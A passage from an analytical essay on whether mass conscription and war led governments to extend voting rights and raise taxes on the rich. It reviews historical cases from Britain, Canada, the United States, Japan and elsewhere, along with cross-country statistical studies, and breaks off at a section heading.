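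According to Hansard, Lord Hugh Cecil argued against the proposal that Parliament had offered these men a legal exemption and was now punishing them for accepting it. He also asked why, if military service was the qualification for a vote, Parliament was giving votes to all the young men of Ireland, where conscription did not apply. He estimated that Parliament was excusing twenty or thirty times as many men there for being Irish as it was excusing in England for their religion.

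Cecil's Irish example is evidence against a strict exchange, and so is the timing, since the government had already been compelling men to fight for two years when the act passed. Compensation fits better, because MPs were applying to votes the kind of fairness that the fair-burden argument applies to taxes. David Lloyd George, then prime minister, later wrote that conscription had made the country see the injustice of sending men to risk their lives for policies they had no share in making. His account helps explain why a bill that had failed in 1913 passed so easily in 1918, but it explains much less about why such a bill existed.

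### Canada's two laws of 1917

Canada's government linked the vote to war service more openly than any other in these cases, and it did so to win an election. In May 1917 Prime Minister Robert Borden broke his promise never to introduce conscription. He then needed an electoral majority for it, and because Quebec was firmly opposed, he had to win the western provinces.

The Military Voters Act gave the vote to everyone in the Canadian forces. This included men under 21, Indigenous soldiers, and about two thousand army nurses, who became the first women with a federal vote, according to *You Don't Vote for Kings* from Canada's History. It also covered British subjects who had served in Canadian units without ever living in Canada. Soldiers could vote for just a party, so their votes could be counted in whichever district the party needed them.

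The War-time Elections Act, passed on 20 September, gave the vote to the wives, widows, mothers, sisters and daughters of men serving overseas. It did not give the vote to Indigenous women, even if their relatives were at the front, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Election of 1917*. The act disfranchised conscientious objectors, as well as Mennonites and Doukhobors, two religious groups exempt from military service. It also disfranchised most men from enemy territories who had become citizens since March 1902, unless they or a close relative had served. Mennonites regained the vote in 1920, according to the Canadian Museum of History's *Racial exclusions*.

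Arthur Meighen, the minister in charge, presented this as justice to soldiers. He argued that the men overseas, in hospital or buried in France were the true voters of Canada, and that their female relatives could speak for those who could not vote. The legal historian Lyndsay Campbell, however, argues in *The War-Time Elections Act and Women Voters in 1917* (2019) that the act's main purpose was to weaken the Liberals in the west. The western provinces had recently given women the vote, and many of those women expected to vote federally as well, but the act stopped most of them.

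Enlistment figures support her. An Edmonton MP told the Commons in July 1917 that Alberta had sent 55 percent of its Canadian- and British-born men of military age, against 36 percent for Ontario and 13 percent for Quebec. A government that wanted to reward sacrifice is unlikely to have begun by denying the vote to most women in the province that had sent the largest share of its men.

The exchange channel fits some of those who gained the vote, such as Indigenous soldiers and men under 21. Most other conscripts could already vote. Soldiers' relatives, by contrast, got the vote because the government expected them to support sending other people's sons to war. Borden's coalition won the December election and went ahead with conscription. The episode also shows how easily a government with a parliamentary majority could take the vote from a minority in wartime, even from naturalized citizens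 with no sympathy for the enemy, such as many Ukrainians.

### The United States

Black Americans fought in large numbers long before most of them could reliably vote. About 180,000 served in the Union army during the Civil War. In April 1865 Abraham Lincoln said he would prefer to give the vote to Black men who were "very intelligent" and to those who had served as soldiers. The Fifteenth Amendment of 1870 went further and barred states from denying any man the vote because of his race. From about 1890, southern states kept most of their Black citizens from voting through poll taxes, literacy tests and primaries open only to white voters.

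More than 350,000 Black Americans served in the First World War and about a million in the Second. Medgar Evers, who had served in France, tried to vote in his Mississippi hometown in 1946, and armed white men turned him and other veterans away. Effective federal protection for Black voters came only with the Voting Rights Act of August 1965, after years of organized protest and the police violence at Selma, Alabama.

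The two world wars had some effect. In 1942 Congress exempted absent servicemen from poll taxes in federal elections, and many veterans became organizers. In *War and Rights*, whose cases include Black American soldiers, Rousseau argues that war reduces rights in the short term but that rights grow as a war becomes longer and larger. Even so, most Black southerners still could not vote after two very large wars.

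A likely reason is that one set of officials needed the soldiers and another controlled the vote. Washington wanted willing Black recruits, but Southern officials ran voter registration and Southern senators could obstruct federal laws. A county registrar in Mississippi would have lost nothing if Black soldiers had fought half-heartedly in France. The models of exchange hide this problem because they treat the elite as a single decision-maker. The Kaiser faced the same problem with the Prussian parliament.

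The Twenty-sixth Amendment, which lowered the voting age from 21 to 18 in July 1971, looks like a much better case of military service helping to win the vote, but it came almost three decades after Congress lowered the draft age to 18 in 1942. While young men were being killed in Vietnam, campaigners argued that anyone old enough to fight was old enough to vote, a slogan that dated from the time of the 1942 change. Georgia lowered its voting age in 1943 and President Eisenhower endorsed the idea in 1954, but little else happened for years.

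The quick ratification of the Twenty-sixth Amendment also had a technical cause. In 1970 Congress lowered the voting age by ordinary law, but the Supreme Court ruled that it could do so only for federal elections. States then faced the expense of keeping two lists of voters, and they ratified the amendment in about a hundred days. The amendment also gave the vote to young women, who had not been drafted. Exchange or compensation probably contributed, but neither explains the 29-year delay or the speed of ratification.

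Britain called up its last conscripts in 1960 and lowered its voting age to 18 in 1969, as The Gazette's *Representation of the People Act 1918* records. It had no draft when it made this change, two years before the United States did.

### Mass armies without the vote

Between the fifth century BC and 221 BC, several large states in China fought for survival with armies of drafted peasants. Ancient writers put some of these armies in the hundreds of thousands. Modern historians distrust those figures, but the armies were clearly very large. Qin, which eventually conquered the other states, registered its households and held groups of neighbours responsible for one another's offences. From the 350s BC it gave soldiers ranks of merit for killing enemies in battle, and higher ranks brought land and legal privileges.

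In 260 BC, during the campaign against Zhao at Changping, the king of Qin went to Henei in person. The historian Sima Qian records that he raised every man there by one rank and sent all those aged 15 and over to the front. This was a clear exchange of rewards for military service, and it involved no political rights. Qin had no elected assembly that peasants could demand to join. Mutual surveillance made desertion risky, and constant war gave the rulers a reason to keep rewarding soldiers, as in Ticchi and Vindigni's account of Prussia.

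Japan is a harder case for the exchange theory, because it had a parliament and European examples to copy. It introduced conscription in January 1873, and peasants in several regions rioted against what they called a blood tax. In its first national election, in 1890, only men aged 25 and over who paid at least 15 yen in direct national taxes could vote, about 1 percent of the population. Parliament lowered the threshold to 10 yen in 1900. Japan put about a million men into the war with Russia of 1904–05, but parliament did not lower the threshold again until 1919, when it set it at 3 yen.

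Japanese campaigners argued that men who served deserved to vote, and in 1911 the lower house passed a bill for universal male suffrage, but the House of Peers rejected it. All men of 25 and over got the vote in 1925, 52 years after conscription began and two decades after the war with Russia. The government cut four army divisions that year. Ministers had more reason to worry about unrest at home, as they remembered the rice riots of 1918, and parliament passed a harsh law against radical organizations in the same session. This sequence fits the threat channel better than exchange, but the threat came from rioters, unions and parties, not from a mutinous army.

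### The vote without a mass army

New Zealand gave the vote to all women aged 21 and over, including Māori women, in September 1893. No version of the bargain that trades military service for the vote helps to explain this reform. The country had no conscription until 1916, and the wars between the colonial government and Māori groups had ended about twenty years earlier. The suffrage campaign grew largely out of the temperance movement, and nearly 32,000 women signed its petitions in 1893. The upper house passed the bill by 20 votes to 18, after two opponents of women's suffrage switched sides in anger at the premier's attempts to manipulate the result. Treisman's survey of democratization includes miscalculations of this kind.

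Finland, then a self-governing part of the Russian Empire, is a less clear example. In 1906 it replaced a diet of four estates with a single-chamber parliament elected by all men and women aged 24 and over. Inkstick Media's *Imagine the War Home* summarizes the work of the political scientist Aili Mari Tripp, who places this change in Finland's struggle for autonomy, during which the Tsar granted demands for the new parliament and universal suffrage.

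The Tsar gave Finns the vote because he was weak. Russia had just lost a mass war to Japan, revolution was spreading through the empire, and a general strike had shut Finland down in the autumn of 1905. Finns had also resisted conscription into the Russian army. More than half of the men called up in 1902 stayed away, and by 1905 the government had given up and accepted a payment instead. Finns therefore won the vote just after they had stopped supplying soldiers. Their leverage came from strikes and Russia's defeat by Japan, which puts Finland under the threat channel even though it had no mass army and was not fighting a mass war itself.

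### Women's suffrage and war

Hardly any state conscripted women, so the exchange theory covers them only if war work counts as service. Cave made that case in 1917, asking MPs whether they could refuse women a voice in the future of a country their self-sacrifice had done so much to save. In June the Commons backed the women's clause by a majority of 330, according to Church Times' *Extension of the franchise* (1917).

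The terms of the clause do not match the argument. To vote, a woman had to be at least 30, and she or her husband had to qualify for the local government vote, generally by owning or renting property. Cave expected five million of the six million new women voters to qualify as wives. Peplow points out that these rules shut out the young single women who had done much of the war work. MPs set the age at 30 to avoid a female majority, since women outnumbered men. Women did not get the vote on equal terms until 1928. The war work and the suffragettes' decision to suspend their militant campaign may each have given former opponents a respectable reason to change their minds, but neither explains which women got the vote.

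Other governments gave the vote to women whose male relatives were away at war or had died in it. Canada did so in 1917. In 1919, Belgium gave a national vote to the widows and mothers of soldiers killed in the war, and to women whom the German occupiers had imprisoned. Most other Belgian women did not get the national vote until 1948. Giving the vote to soldiers' relatives treats the soldier as the person who earned it and the relative as someone who casts it for him.

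In Tripp's account, war and revolution remove ruling groups, the new rulers have to write new constitutions, and existing women's movements can press their case while the rules are being written. This explanation does not depend on rewards. At least 24 European countries, many of them new states formed out of fallen empires, gave women the vote in the six years after the First World War. Tripp's account would explain the change in Germany, where women had no vote in October 1918 and an equal vote by mid-November. It also implies that a war fought largely by machines could still lead to wider rights if it brought a government down.

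The record of women's suffrage in countries that fought in the First World War and countries that did not is hard to reconcile with any theory that sacrifice in war wins the vote. Denmark gave women the vote in 1915 and the Netherlands in 1919, and both were neutral. France lost well over a million soldiers, but its Senate blocked women's suffrage in 1922, and French women got the vote only in 1944. Switzerland required men to do military service throughout the twentieth century and refused women a federal vote until 1971. The belief that soldiers earn the vote can also be used to justify excluding everyone who does not fight.

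### Choosing cases and separating causes

Anyone who looks for a war around the time of a famous extension of the vote will usually find one. The cases above look less one-sided when compared with extensions that came without a war and wars that brought no new voting rights.

| | Major extension of the vote within about five years | No such extension |
|---|---|---|
| **Mass army at war** | Prussia, 1918; Britain, 1918; soldiers' relatives in Canada, 1917 | Qin; Japan after 1905; Black southerners after 1918 and 1945; French women after 1918 |
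| **No mass army at war** | New Zealand, 1893; Finland, 1906; Japan, 1925; British 18-year-olds, 1969 | Most countries in most years |

Historians rarely write about years with neither a mass war nor an extension of the vote, because nothing notable happened in them. But without counting those years, nobody can tell whether war makes an extension more likely. Suppose we had records for 1,000 country-years (one country observed for one year), with mass wars under way in 100 of them, and that 8 extensions came in those 100 and 72 in the other 900. The rate would be 8 percent in both groups, so extensions would be no more likely in wartime. A book about only the 8 wartime extensions could describe each one accurately and still convince readers that war wins people the vote.

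The table also has a selection problem, because it contains only well-documented countries, most of which became democracies. Its entries also depend on what counts as a case. Germany in 1867 does not fit neatly in either row, since the government made its proposal before one short war and held the election after it. Counting Black southerners separately from other Americans adds two failures, and counting each British reform before 1914 would add three successes without a mass army.

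Separating causes that arrived together is even harder. Between 1917 and 1920, European governments faced mass armies, food shortages, strikes, the example of the Russian Revolution and well-organized labour and women's movements. Each gave them a reason to extend the vote, and several also affected neutral countries. In Britain, the electoral register had also broken down and an election was overdue. Reading more speeches by Cave or Lloyd George would not show how MPs would have voted with the same strikes but no war.

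Britain had also been extending the vote for more than eighty years before it conscripted anyone, so the war may only have brought forward a reform that was coming anyway. Getting the vote in 1918 rather than, say, 1925 mattered a great deal to the people concerned, but the war's effect would be much smaller than if they would otherwise never have received it. Statistical comparisons across many countries, including the one behind the claim that conscription raises the chance of male suffrage only in wartime, can at least include the uneventful years that case histories omit.

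## Cross-country statistics on conscription and suffrage

Ingesson and colleagues made the most direct statistical comparison across countries, using records that begin in 1817. For each country in each year, they recorded whether the army recruited mainly by conscription, whether the country was at war, and whether it extended the vote to men of a new social or economic class. A conflict counted as a war if it caused at least 1,000 battle deaths within twelve months.

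Ingesson and colleagues had data for 9,480 country-years but dropped every year in which all men could already vote, because no further extension to men was possible. That left 1,371 country-years with 47 extensions of the vote, the earliest in Portugal in 1834 and the latest in Brazil in 1985. Overall, countries with conscription were no more likely to extend the vote than countries without it. A strong pattern appeared only when the researchers let the effect of conscription differ between war and peace (a statistical interaction).

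With everything else about each country unchanged, the estimated yearly probability of a suffrage extension averaged about 1.5 percent without conscription, whether or not there was a war. With conscription, it was 2.3 percent in peacetime and 11.9 percent in wartime. Chance would not readily explain the difference between the 11.9 percent and the other figures. This is the best statistical support for the exchange channel, because conscripts seem to have gained the vote mainly when they were likely to be killed.

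### How much evidence supports the 11.9 percent

The percentages come from a smaller sample of 837 country-years, for which Ingesson and colleagues also had figures on income, economic growth, urbanization, family farming, and revenue from oil and minerals. They do not report how many extensions occurred in country-years with both conscription and war, but their averages allow a rough estimate. Of the 837 country-years, about 3 percent (roughly 25) had an extension, 87 percent had conscription, and 14 percent had a war. If wars were equally common with and without conscription, about 100 country-years had both, and a rate of 11.9 percent implies about a dozen extensions. Reclassifying three or four of those would lower the rate by a quarter or a third.

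On the same assumption, only about 15 country-years had a war without conscription. These cases matter most for testing the theory, because they separate the effect of drafting men from the effect of war itself. If the chance of a suffrage extension is 1.5 percent a year, the chance of seeing at least one in 15 country-years is only about one in five. Many of these years may come from Britain before 1916, so the comparison may partly be between Britain and continental Europe.

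The result also changes when the model controls for other characteristics of each country. The table below converts the published coefficients into odds, meaning the chance that an extension happens divided by the chance that it does not. A country at peace without conscription has odds of 1.

| | Without controls (1,366 country-years) | With controls (837 country-years) |
|---|---|---|
| Peace, no conscription | 1 | 1 |
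| War, no conscription | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Peace, conscription | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| War, conscription | 2.0 | 9.0 |

Without controls, countries with conscription extended the vote less often in peacetime than countries without it. In wartime, their odds of extending it were only twice those of a peaceful country without conscription, compared with nine times when controls were added. The controls themselves or the loss of more than 500 country-years could explain the change. The finding that countries with conscription extended the vote much more often at war than at peace is sturdier, because it holds in both versions. The size of the interaction is very uncertain. With controls, conscription multiplied the odds of an extension by about 1.4 in peace and 10 in war, a sevenfold difference with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1.1 to nearly 50.

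Timing is another difficulty. To guard against reverse causation, Ingesson and colleagues matched each extension of the suffrage with conditions in the previous year. A reform in 1919 therefore counts as wartime if the country was still fighting in 1918, although by then its rulers needed fewer recruits and may have feared returning soldiers. Bismarck's extension of 1867 would also count, because Prussia had fought Austria in 1866, although he did not need it to raise an army. The result held when Ingesson and colleagues matched extensions with wars in the same year, and when they took account of wars that had just ended. But yearly data cannot show whether a reform in 1918 came before or after the armistice.

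Several countries may also have extended the vote because of the same war. The statistical method accounts for similarities between years in the same country, but not between countries in the same year. Three countries that widened the franchise at the end of the First World War, for example, would share much of the same background and should count as fewer than three independent cases. Ingesson and colleagues point out that extensions were spread over most of the period, but the dozen or so wartime extensions could still be concentrated in a few years. None of the extra models they describe leaves out the First World War.

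Dropping countries with full male suffrage made sense for this question, but it removed about 86 percent of the country-years. The United States is excluded because it had formally given all men the vote before the conscription data begin, so the long exclusion of Black southerners does not count against the theory in this analysis. Most of today's democracies are missing too, so the 11.9 percent figure does not show whether people who already have the vote are safer with a conscript army.

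### Can the statistics separate exchange from threat?

Exchange and threat could both produce more suffrage extensions around wars, so Ingesson and colleagues also looked for the broader postwar reforms that threat should produce. In 6,317 country-years that began under authoritarian rule, conscription had no detectable link to transitions to democracy, even after wars. It also did not make countries more likely to pass reforms that gave the vote only to women, whom hardly any state drafted. Ingesson and colleagues concluded that exchange explained their results better than threat.

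These null results are too imprecise to rule out that conscription combined with war helped women get the vote, or promoted democracy, as much as it helped men get the vote. On the models' logarithmic scale, the interaction between conscription and war was 2.00 for male suffrage. For women's suffrage it was 0.29, with a margin of error of about 3 in either direction. For transitions to democracy, where the test used the end of a war, it was −0.01, with a margin of about 2.5, so both ranges include 2.00.

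The test for women also omits some of the most relevant reforms, because laws that gave the vote to new groups of men and women together, as Britain's did in 1918, count as male extensions. Teele (2020), in *Women & the Vote*, finds that 15 percent of the countries that granted women's suffrage did so in a universal reform, while 44 percent did so gradually after some men already had the vote. She argues that politicians in the gradual cases supported women's suffrage when they faced competition and expected women to vote for their party. War could still have helped in ways that a test of conscription could easily miss. *War, revolution, and the expansion of women's political representation* links many women's gains to the collapse of empires after the world wars.

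Scholars also disagree about how rulers who feared revolution would respond. In *Workers of the World, Unite!*, the economists Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen argue that such rulers would concede only as much as they needed to calm the opposition. Extending the vote was a visible concession, but rulers could still limit its effects, for example by keeping an upper house under aristocratic control. On this view, the threat of revolution should produce wider suffrage without full democracy, the same pattern that Ingesson and colleagues attribute to exchange. Fear of armed men could also explain why reforms favoured men over women. The main remaining way to distinguish exchange from threat is timing, which yearly data measure poorly.

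### Revolutions in neighbouring countries

Aidt and Jensen tested the threat channel using revolutions in other countries rather than conscription. They reasoned that news of these revolutions would encourage opponents at home and alarm rulers. Rulers' fear is hard to measure, and protest at home is a poor substitute because, as Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* explains, something else may cause both the protest and the reform. Aidt and Jensen listed 42 revolutionary events in Europe between 1820 and 1938 and based their main results on 16 major ones. An event qualified if at least two armed blocs with substantial popular support controlled important parts of the state for a month or more.

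Aidt and Jensen found that in 12 Western European countries, each additional revolution elsewhere in Europe was associated with a rise of about two percentage points in the share of men who could vote. It also raised the odds of a major suffrage reform that year by 75 percent, which would turn a 3 percent chance into about 5 percent. Revolutions had more effect on nearby countries, and less effect where incomes were more unequal and the rich had more to lose from a wider electorate. In March 1848, for instance, the Danish king could follow the revolution's advance across central Europe day by day, and on the 18th he announced he was willing to broaden the franchise. Their estimate barely changed when Aidt and Jensen used only the years from 1820 to 1913, so the First World War and the revolutions that followed it cannot explain the result.

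However, European revolutions came in waves, so it is hard to separate their effect from that of other changes across the continent. In the 12-country sample, country and year alone account for 87 percent of the variation in the measure of revolutions that gives nearby ones more weight. When Aidt and Jensen allowed for anything that affected all countries in the same year, their estimates became less certain, but nearby revolutions still predicted reform. They also estimate that unmeasured differences between countries would have to matter at least 2.5 times as much as the measured ones to explain away their main result.

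Frequent unrest at home may instead make rulers less likely to share power. Castañeda Dower, Finkel and colleagues (2017) found that peasants in Imperial Russia received less representation in new local governments in districts where peasant unrest had been more frequent over the preceding decade. This fits Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, in which constant unrest makes rulers' promises to redistribute money believable, so rulers have less need to extend the vote. Revolutions abroad alarm rulers less often, so the Russian result does not contradict the European one. But it does make the number of riots a poor measure of people's bargaining power.

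War had a less consistent effect than revolution. Aidt and Jensen found that war was associated with a rise of three to four percentage points in the share of men who could vote, but war did not reliably predict when reforms happened. They did not distinguish conscript armies from professional ones, so their study is only a partial test of the exchange of voting rights for military service.

### Does the size of the army matter?

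Przeworski (2009), in *Conquered or Granted?*, studied suffrage extensions worldwide since the first representative institutions. He concluded that poorer men gained the vote by threatening revolution, and that when political parties expected to benefit, they supported votes for women. His results weigh against the exchange channel, especially because Ingesson and colleagues took their record of extensions from his data. He found that the size of the military "never matters", and neither does its growth over the following year. He checked future growth because Ticchi and Vindigni's theory, as he read it, implies that rulers extend the vote before they mobilize. He also found no difference between wartime and ordinary peacetime.

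These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Przeworski looked at army size and war separately, whereas Ingesson and colleagues found an effect only when conscription and war came together. Serving in a large army is much less demanding in peacetime than in war, and a state that fights with volunteers doesn't need to bargain with conscripts. But neither study tested army size and war in combination, and machines would change the size of armies most directly. A state with a small conscript army might still have to bargain if only the legal duty to serve matters, but it might not if the number of soldiers matters.

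Przeworski's evidence for the threat channel also has a gap. According to Aidt and Jensen, he measured threat through riots and strikes and tested it on the years after the First World War, so he missed much of the period in which European countries extended the vote. The one clear connection he found with war was that countries were much more likely to lower the voting age in postwar periods. Of 158 such changes, 98 came when suffrage was already universal. Wars may therefore bring smaller gains even after most people have won the vote, though the postwar timing fits compensation or fear better than wartime recruitment as an explanation.

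Stephan Pfaffenzeller's *Conscription and Democracy* (2010) used the same conscription data as Ingesson and colleagues and found no effect on democracy, its stability or coups. He mostly compared countries instead of following each country over time. That approach could easily miss an effect confined to a few years of war, so his result does not refute theirs. Ingesson and colleagues agree with him about stability and coups, and they also found no effect of conscription on suffrage in peacetime.

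None of these measures shows what share of the population fought in a particular war. Ingesson and colleagues count a small colonial war fought by a country with conscription the same as a world war. Very large mobilizations have been rare. In a 2019 talk, Rousseau said that countries had mobilized more than 5 percent of their population for an interstate war only 122 times, and his examples count the United States separately in 1943, 1944 and 1945.

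Rousseau has since published statistical studies of Europe from 1900 to 1950 and of the world from 1893 to 2011. He argues that rights expand in a long war only if the government needs large-scale mobilization. In the talk, his example was the war on terror, which created pressure to restrict rights but did not expand them. A major war fought mostly by machines could have the same result, because the government would have reasons to claim emergency powers but would need few people to fight.

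### War and revolution at the same time

The exchange and threat explanations are hardest to separate between 1917 and 1919, when Europe had both mass conscript armies and revolutions. Aidt and Jensen list the Netherlands, Sweden, Norway, Italy and Belgium among the countries whose reforms followed the revolutions in Russia in 1917 and Hungary in 1918. Italy and Belgium had fought in the war, so either explanation fits their reforms. The Netherlands, Sweden and Norway had been neutral, so their governments had no wartime sacrifice to reward. Fear of revolution, or domestic campaigns that would have succeeded anyway, more easily explain their reforms.

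Ingesson and colleagues did not measure revolutions abroad, and Aidt and Jensen did not measure conscription. Including both in one analysis would help, but the result would depend on a few informative cases, such as countries that fought with conscripts when no revolution was nearby, and neutral countries close to one. The analysis still could not fully separate the two causes, because the war helped bring about the Russian Revolution. Comparing only countries equally exposed to revolution would therefore leave out part of the war's effect.

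The evidence that rulers extended the vote because they feared revolt is somewhat stronger than the evidence that they did so in exchange for military service. It covers more reforms and still holds when the First World War is excluded. People can threaten revolt without serving as soldiers, but the evidence about revolt comes from a time when rulers needed human beings to put revolts down.

### Countries where all men can already vote

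For most democracies today, the more relevant question is whether a conscript army helps people keep their rights. Ingesson and colleagues found that democracies with conscription were no less likely to collapse into authoritarian rule, or to suffer coups, than democracies without it. Argentina had conscription during its coups, and the Chilean army used conscripts in its 1973 coup. Ingesson and colleagues suggest that officers' attitudes matter more than how an army recruits, because conscripts may support a coup, and those who oppose it would find it hard to organize a refusal.

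This is mildly reassuring about countries that have ended the draft, but the estimate is imprecise. With controls, it is compatible with conscription lowering the odds of collapse by about 40 percent or raising them by about 80 percent. The comparison is also between two kinds of human army, conscript and professional, and soldiers in either can refuse orders. These studies don't show whether ending conscription makes governments more likely to narrow the franchise, because Ingesson and colleagues counted only extensions and Przeworski set aside cases in which governments took the vote away.

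A government funded by oil may be the closest parallel in these data to one that doesn't need its people. Ingesson and colleagues included revenue from oil and minerals in their models because it may free governments from relying on citizens. When the share of revenue from these sources was ten percentage points higher, the odds of a transition to democracy were about 45 percent lower, but extensions of the male vote were no less common, and if anything slightly more so. This is weak evidence about cause, because oil states differ from other countries in many ways and oil revenue was only a control in these models. Still, it suggests that a government with little need of its citizens might let them vote without becoming a democracy.

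## Tax records and the deaths of conscripts

If mass armies gave poorer people real bargaining power, we would expect them to have used it to win more than the vote, such as higher taxes on the rich. In the United States, the top marginal income tax rate rose from 7 percent in 1915 to 77 percent in 1918. In France, it rose from 2 percent in 1915 to 50 percent in 1920.

Scheve and Stasavage's *Taxing the Rich* (2015) records the top rate of national income tax in 20 countries between 1800 and 2013, and the top rate of inheritance tax in 19. Scheve and Stasavage used top rates because politicians argued about them, they tend to move with the taxes rich people actually pay, and records survive for many countries. According to *The Conscription of Wealth*, a summary by the Russell Sage Foundation, which helped fund the project, they apply the 2 percent threshold for mass mobilization to wars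 between states.

The First World War offers the clearest comparison, because some rich countries fought it with mass armies and others stayed out. In *Taxation as Compensation*, a review of the book that came out of this research, the law professor Daniel Hemel reports that the average top rate of income tax in the countries that mobilized rose from 4 percent in 1913 to 63 percent in 1920. In the countries that did not, it rose from 10 to 17 percent. The rise was 52 percentage points larger in the mobilizing countries (59 minus 7). This calculation, called difference-in-differences, attributes the whole gap to the war, so it assumes that rates in the two groups would otherwise have moved together. That assumption is reasonable because the rates had followed similar trends before the war. The gap was smaller in the Second World War, partly because rates were already high and partly because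 neutral countries also raised theirs steeply.

### War compared with the vote

In *The Conscription of Wealth*, Scheve and Stasavage (2010) argued that in the absence of war, neither universal suffrage nor left-wing government was associated with large increases in progressive taxation. This challenged the assumption, held by many economists and political scientists, that taxes on the rich rose because poor people got the vote. Many inheritance taxes are very old, but rates high enough to reduce inequality are recent. In *Democracy, War, and Wealth*, Scheve and Stasavage linked those high rates to mass war and found little sign that the suffrage mattered.

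In 1900, the average top rate of income tax was lower in countries where all men could vote than in countries where they could not. Top rates did not rise noticeably in the ten years after a country adopted universal male suffrage, and in Britain they did not rise soon after any of the nineteenth-century Reform Acts. Hemel points out that Scheve and Stasavage did not examine votes for women, which other researchers have linked to more progressive economic policies.

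Their statistical models divide the two centuries into five-year periods. In one model, which compares each country with its own average, a mass war raised the top rate of income tax by about 17 points. In another, which takes the country's previous top rate into account, the increase was about 15 points. Universal male suffrage had an estimated effect of 0.4 points in the first model and −2.2 in the second. The first of these estimates has a margin of error of about 12 points in either direction. The second is much more precise, and it does not support the idea that the vote alone quickly brought higher taxes on the rich.

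The vote may still have been necessary. When Scheve and Stasavage let the effect of war differ between political systems, the effect in their first model was about 24 points in countries with competitive elections and only 1 point elsewhere. In the second model it was 16 and 11 points, a difference that could be due to chance. The political scientist Lukas Haffert similarly observes in his 2016 EuropeNow review, *Taxing the Rich*, that Germany and Austria raised taxes on the rich only after the war had ended and they had become democracies. Taxing the rich heavily might require both a mass war, which gives people a reason to do it, and elections, which give them the means. This would fit the fair-burden argument.

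A separate study by the economist Juliana Londoño Vélez, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Does war drive progressive income taxation*, also finds that mass wars raised top tax rates and that democracy did not. The increases outlasted the wars. Her study is only a partial check because it uses the same 2 percent threshold and some of Scheve and Stasavage's data.

### Did governments simply need the money?

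Wars are expensive, and a government short of money may tax the rich because they have the most. Scheve and Stasavage reply that this would explain higher taxes in general, but not why the burden rose so much more on the rich than on everyone else. They cite estimates of the share of income that people in Britain paid in all taxes, including taxes on goods.

| Annual income | 1913 | 1918 | 1937 | 1941 |
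|---|---|---|---|---|
| £100 | 5.4% | 9.9% | 10.4% | 19.1% |
| £1,000 | 5.2% | 16.9% | 11.8% | 32.2% |
| £10,000 | 8.0% | 42.5% | 39.1% | 68.3% |
| £50,000 | 8.4% | 50.6% | 56.7% | 90.7% |

Between 1913 and 1918 the tax burden on someone earning £100 a year nearly doubled, while the burden on someone earning £50,000 rose sixfold. Scheve and Stasavage add that the governments in the worst financial trouble were not the ones that taxed the rich most. The timing of Canada's income tax also fits their argument. The government at first paid for the war with borrowing, tariffs and consumption taxes, and as late as April 1917 its finance minister rejected an income tax. In May, Prime Minister Borden announced conscription. Unions and the left demanded the "conscription of wealth" as well, and in July the government introduced an income tax.

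However, a government that needs money could tax the rich steeply without any concern for fairness. In *The Costs of War* (2025), the political scientist Denis Tchaouchev shows this with a model in which two parties compete for office and must raise enough tax to service the war debt. Every tax loses votes, so both parties tax whichever class yields more money for each vote lost. Suppose either party would lose 60,000 votes by raising another £10 million from the poor, but only 20,000 by raising it from the rich. Both would raise it from the rich. In a sufficiently unequal society, more debt therefore makes taxes more progressive, as long as the rich cannot use their money to lobby against the increases.

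Interwar Britain was that kind of society. The top tenth of earners received about 39 percent of all income just after the war, and the richest 5 percent of households held 82 percent of wealth. Public debt rose from 30 percent of national output in 1913 to 144 percent in 1918, and debt service took more than 40 percent of the government's budget in 1925. Tchaouchev notes that income tax rates rose and fell much as the debt did over these years. Debt would also explain why taxes stayed high long after the soldiers came home.

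Sweden, which was neutral in both world wars, gives some idea of how a need for money can change taxes without mass casualties. Torregrosa-Hetland and Sabaté (2021), in *Income taxes and redistribution in the early twentieth century*, describe how it introduced temporary defence taxes in both wars and then made them permanent. By the end of the Second World War, marginal rates had risen by similar proportions across the range of incomes, nearly tripling for low earners and more than tripling for high earners. Sweden's marginal rates rose less than those of the countries at war, and a far larger share of its people paid income tax, about half the population in the early 1920s.

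Torregrosa-Hetland and Sabaté also show that top tax rates can be misleading. They simulated the income tax that people at every income level paid in Sweden, Britain and the United States. In the First World War, the British and American income taxes raised more money and became more progressive. In the Second World War they raised still more but became less progressive, even though top rates passed 90 percent, because millions of people on low and middle incomes began to pay. The tax still reduced inequality more than before because it had become so large. Rich Americans also paid less than the top rates suggest, since they could deduct gifts to charity and owed no tax on interest from some war bonds. The link between mass war and more progressive taxes is therefore stronger for the First World War than for the Second.

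### Ruined countries and powerful elites

Mass war did not raise taxes on the rich equally everywhere. In his review, Haffert suggests that much of the result may come from Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which all sent soldiers to fight abroad. Continental European countries raised their rates much less or soon lowered them again. Haffert suggests that where civilians had also suffered badly, people may have found it harder to argue that soldiers had borne an unfair share, and governments may have needed the tax system to help with rebuilding.

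*War mobilization or war destruction* (Haffert 2019) develops the second reason by comparing 13 countries that fought with seven that did not mobilize. Where war had wrecked factories, housing and railways, opponents of high taxes could argue that the country needed the savings of the rich to rebuild. Haffert finds some evidence that heavy destruction held down top rates of income and inheritance tax, and he traces the argument through West German tax debates after 1945. Germany's industrial plant had survived surprisingly well, but people did not know that then. France after 1918 fits less well, because its top rate still reached 50 percent even though the war had devastated its north.

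Top rates also leave out one-off taxes on wealth. In 1952 West Germany adopted the *Lastenausgleich*, or "burden equalisation", which made people whose property had survived the war compensate those who had lost theirs. *Taxing Wealth and Enrichment* (2026) puts the resulting liabilities at roughly 60 percent of that year's national income. France imposed a "national solidarity levy" in 1945, but it was much smaller, and inflation eroded more of the payments. West Germany therefore had one of the largest wealth levies of the period, even though its income tax alone suggests that it spared the rich after the war. The levy was justified as a fair way to share the war's burdens among property owners, rather than between soldiers and the rich.

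Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, examine whether the rich can resist higher taxes during mass wars. The poor want the rich to pay more in return for conscription, while the rich expect the war to cost them wealth and want to pay less. Dorr and Shin studied up to 18 countries from the late nineteenth century to the 2010s, and US Senate votes on tax bills between 1913 and 2008. They conclude that mass war raised taxes on the rich only where elites lacked the economic resources to prevent it. They measured those resources by the elites' share of national income. If they are right, a very rich and concentrated group, as AI owners could become, might avoid such taxes even in a war that needed millions of soldiers.

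### Fairness or bargaining power

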